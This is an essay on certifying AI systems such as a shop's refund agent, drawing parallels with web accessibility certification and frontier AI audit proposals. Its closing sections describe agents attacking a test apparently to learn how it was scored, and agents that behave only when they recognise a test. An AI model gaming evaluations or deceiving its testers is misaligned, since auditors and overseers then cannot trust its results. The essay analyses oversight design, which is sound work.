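A certificate for an AI system, like a web page's conformance claim, can become false after a single change, so it needs an expiry date and a list of changes that end it sooner. The refund agent's list includes a new model version, a new tool, a higher payment limit and a new language. If the shop rents its model from an AI company, the shop needs a contract that keeps the version the same or guarantees notice of any update.

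Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check by how fast the thing being checked changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review each major release or incident when it happens, and use automated monitoring for the system's day-to-day behaviour. A certificate would lose its status automatically after a material change. They concede that there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

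Some changes are not on any list, so the certifier also reviews 500 random claims every month. At a failure rate of 0.3 percent, it should find one or two minor failures. Five or more would occur by chance in about 2 percent of months, so that many trigger a new test. If the failure rate tripled, the reviews would detect the increase within three months about 85 percent of the time.

The tests need an end date too. pawn002 recommends sunset clauses for AI benchmarks and a named process for replacing a benchmark when better evidence appears, because the contrast formula had neither. The expiry rules are failing if the shop calls every update minor or leaves a known fault in place to keep its certificate. The Section 508 safe harbor gives agencies a small reason to leave known faults in place too. A quick partial retest for repairs would remove most of the shop's incentive to do so.

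### Step 7: Handle complaints

Complaints can reveal failures that the sample missed. Suppose the agent makes 50 severe failures a month and one affected customer in ten complains. The certifier would receive about five complaints a month, whereas a sample of 3,000 claims would have about a 22 percent chance of containing no severe failure.

The shop and the certifier must decide who receives complaints and what happens next. In the example, every refusal includes a contact, a person reviews the claim within five working days, and the certifier gets a copy. After a confirmed severe failure, the shop stops using the agent for that kind of claim until it finds the cause. It has 30 days to repair a minor fault. The court orders on websites set similar repair periods, but 30 days is too long to leave a severe failure unrepaired when an agent handles thousands of claims a day.

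As with websites, a fall in complaints is not reassuring, because customers may be unable to find the form or may give up after a long wait. People also rarely complain about receiving money they are not owed, so this step mostly finds failures that hurt customers. The certifier has to look for other failures in the payment records. It is also a bad sign if the shop pays each person who complains but never fixes the cause.

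### Certifying the product or the organisation

The seven steps certify a product. A certifier could instead examine the organisation behind it, checking who is responsible for the agent, how staff approve changes and what they do after a failure. Accessibility and AI each have a European or international standard for organisations.

WCAG is an output standard, meaning it describes the properties a finished page should have. In *The next big leap in digital accessibility*, Fiers (2026) argues that organisations should use it alongside EN 17161, a European management standard that describes how an organisation should work. EN 17161 requires senior managers to adopt and fund an accessibility policy, and staff to involve users and consider accessibility from planning to customer support. It can address needs that WCAG leaves out. For example, no criterion can define "understandable" for every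 audience, but an organisation can have a process for asking its own audience what they find understandable.

Fiers, who works for the accessibility software company Deque, also sees EN 17161 as a remedy for the weakness of WCAG 3's assertions. An organisation would have to document the procedures it claims to follow and measure whether they work. It could show the records to an auditor without publishing them, which would help companies whose lawyers object to public assertions.

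CEN-CENELEC's *Design for All approach* (2025), a draft revision of EN 17161, has clauses on leadership, planning, internal audits and correcting faults. The drafters intend it to support the procedural requirements for services in the European Accessibility Act. The Swedish institute RISE already audits organisations against the standard and issues certificates.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, does a similar job for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It follows the same general plan, starting with the organisation's context and leadership. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit in which auditors first review the management system's documents and design, then examine how well it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with annual checks. A companion standard from ISO (2025), ISO/IEC 42006,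 sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates.

| | EN 17161 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| What auditors examine | How an organisation manages accessibility | How an organisation manages its AI |
| Typical evidence | Policy, user involvement, internal audits, corrected faults | Policy, risk management, controls, internal audits |
| What it cannot show | That a blind customer can use the checkout | That the refund agent makes few errors |

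The last row follows from the standards' scope. The 2019 edition of EN 17161 from the Slovenian standards body SIST states that the standard gives no technical design specifications. *ISO 42001 requirements explained*, a guide from the inspection and certification company TÜV NORD, likewise distinguishes managing AI from specifying how an individual system should be designed. The shop could therefore hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and keep excellent records of its refund agent's failures while still having 570 failures a month.

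The Department of Justice rejected policy-based compliance for websites partly for this reason, and partly because it lacked data showing that better-organised bodies get better results. There seems to be no such data for ISO/IEC 42001 either.

But product certificates go out of date, and an organisation that manages changes well is more likely to keep its next version within the tolerance. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for the most advanced models. Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities, while auditing the company's governance covers more and stays useful for longer.

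The shop therefore needs the product certificate first. An audit of its management could justify a longer period before the next full test, but it should not replace the test. If the shop can afford only one of the two, it should choose the test, because customers learn more from a review of 3,000 claims than from an audit of the shop's management.

### Outside audits of frontier AI

Governments and companies are considering more ambitious certification for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit's conclusions.

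| Level | Length | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The model's answers and the company's statements | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some internals, decision records and staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
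| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and relevant records, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art. It treats the top two levels as not yet feasible. Some of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. The refund certificate is closest to AAL-1, because the certifier relies on the shop's assurance that the log is complete.

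The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from July, would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, the bill also provides for private verifiers, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to judge whether the developers' safeguards are adequate. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". Two competent verifiers could disagree about that, as the psychiatrists did about chatbot answers.

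The bill gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems. A verifier loses its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. It also loses its licence if its methods become obsolete. The bill's definition of a frontier model is less flexible. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the law would not cover those models.

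Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of each frontier developer's tests and risk reports. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.

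Cost is the weakest objection for the largest developers. Annual AAL-2 audits would cost about $3 million over three years, or 0.3 percent of the $1 billion in AI spending that triggers the bill's audit duty. A small company selling a refund agent could not afford this, which is a good reason to scale the audit to the product.

Auditor independence is a more serious problem. Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that pay for their own evaluations with banks that paid for the ratings of their own securities before the 2008 financial crisis. In other fields, auditors often limit their dependence on one client to 10 or 15 percent of their fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven equal-sized clients to stay under 15 percent, and eleven to stay under 10. Brundage and colleagues accept that the small number of such developers makes these limits hard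 to meet, and want alternatives to direct payment.

An auditor that takes no fee can still depend on the company for access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on OpenAI's July incident, is unusually open about this. OpenAI did not pay METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected judgement calls during drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. This openness makes the report more trustworthy, but a law guaranteeing access would have removed much of the pressure on METR.

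Large firms could also shape the certification system to suit themselves. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). A company may want stricter rules that also bind its competitors, so this support does not show the bill is weak. But most people who can test these models work for the companies that make them, and many outside experts own shares in those companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Nguyen and colleagues would have neutral funders pay for writing the standards and let companies pay for shared testing tools. They would also put funding and access to models in one agreement so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

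Auditors also lack settled methods. Brundage and colleagues find no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes the concern that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that auditors should certify processes and continuous monitoring, not a model's score on one day. That avoids stale results, but it brings back the weakness of management standards unless the monitoring also counts actual failures.

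### Where the comparison with websites weakens

Four differences limit how much a certifier can borrow from web accessibility.

**One AI failure can be catastrophic.** An inaccessible website can do lasting harm, for instance by preventing a blind person from voting, but the harm usually builds up over many visits, and owners can repair the site in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act concerns single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A tolerance of 100 failures a month, already uncomfortable for a refund agent, is absurd for a model that could help build a biological weapon.

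**Attackers search for faults.** People who search websites for accessibility faults, such as plaintiffs with automated checkers, tell the owner what they find. But a fraudster who finds a way to trick the refund agent keeps quiet and reuses or sells it. The agent's failure rate could then rise from 0.1 percent to several percent in a weekend without any change to the software.

**The system changes after the test.** Websites change constantly too, but a web developer who edits a template knows which pages use it, while a new version of a model may behave differently on any claim. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks.

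**The system may react to the test.** A web page with an unlabelled button has the same fault whether or not an auditor is looking. By contrast, METR concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored. Hugging Face had thought they were trying to steal the answers. METR inferred the agents' motive from a very large volume of records, which its staff reviewed largely with AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The agents in the attack were also working on hacking tasks, so a refund agent is unlikely to go that far. But a certifier cannot rely on a score alone if the system may be working on the scoring instead of the task.

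A supporter of certification can accept all four differences and reply that they call for a stricter tolerance rather than giving up on certificates. Without certificates, companies would still release the same systems, and buyers would have only the companies' own claims. This reply works well for the first three differences, because a certifier can require barriers outside the model where a failure would be severe, hire skilled attackers, and shorten the certificate's life.

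It works less well for the fourth, because an agent that behaves only when it recognises a test could meet any tolerance. The certifier needs evidence from situations the system cannot prepare for. Car regulators faced this problem when Volkswagen's software detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. European regulators kept certification and now also measure emissions on the road. The refund certificate already rests mainly on such evidence, because the certifier reviewed claims the agent had handled in ordinary use.

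That method fails for catastrophic risks, because the certifier cannot wait for a month of real use to find out whether a model helps someone build a weapon. The certifier has to test beforehand, and detecting deliberate deception requires AAL-3 or AAL-4 access and tools, which do not yet exist. A certifier who cannot rule out that a model is deceiving its testers should refuse the certificate and publish the reason.
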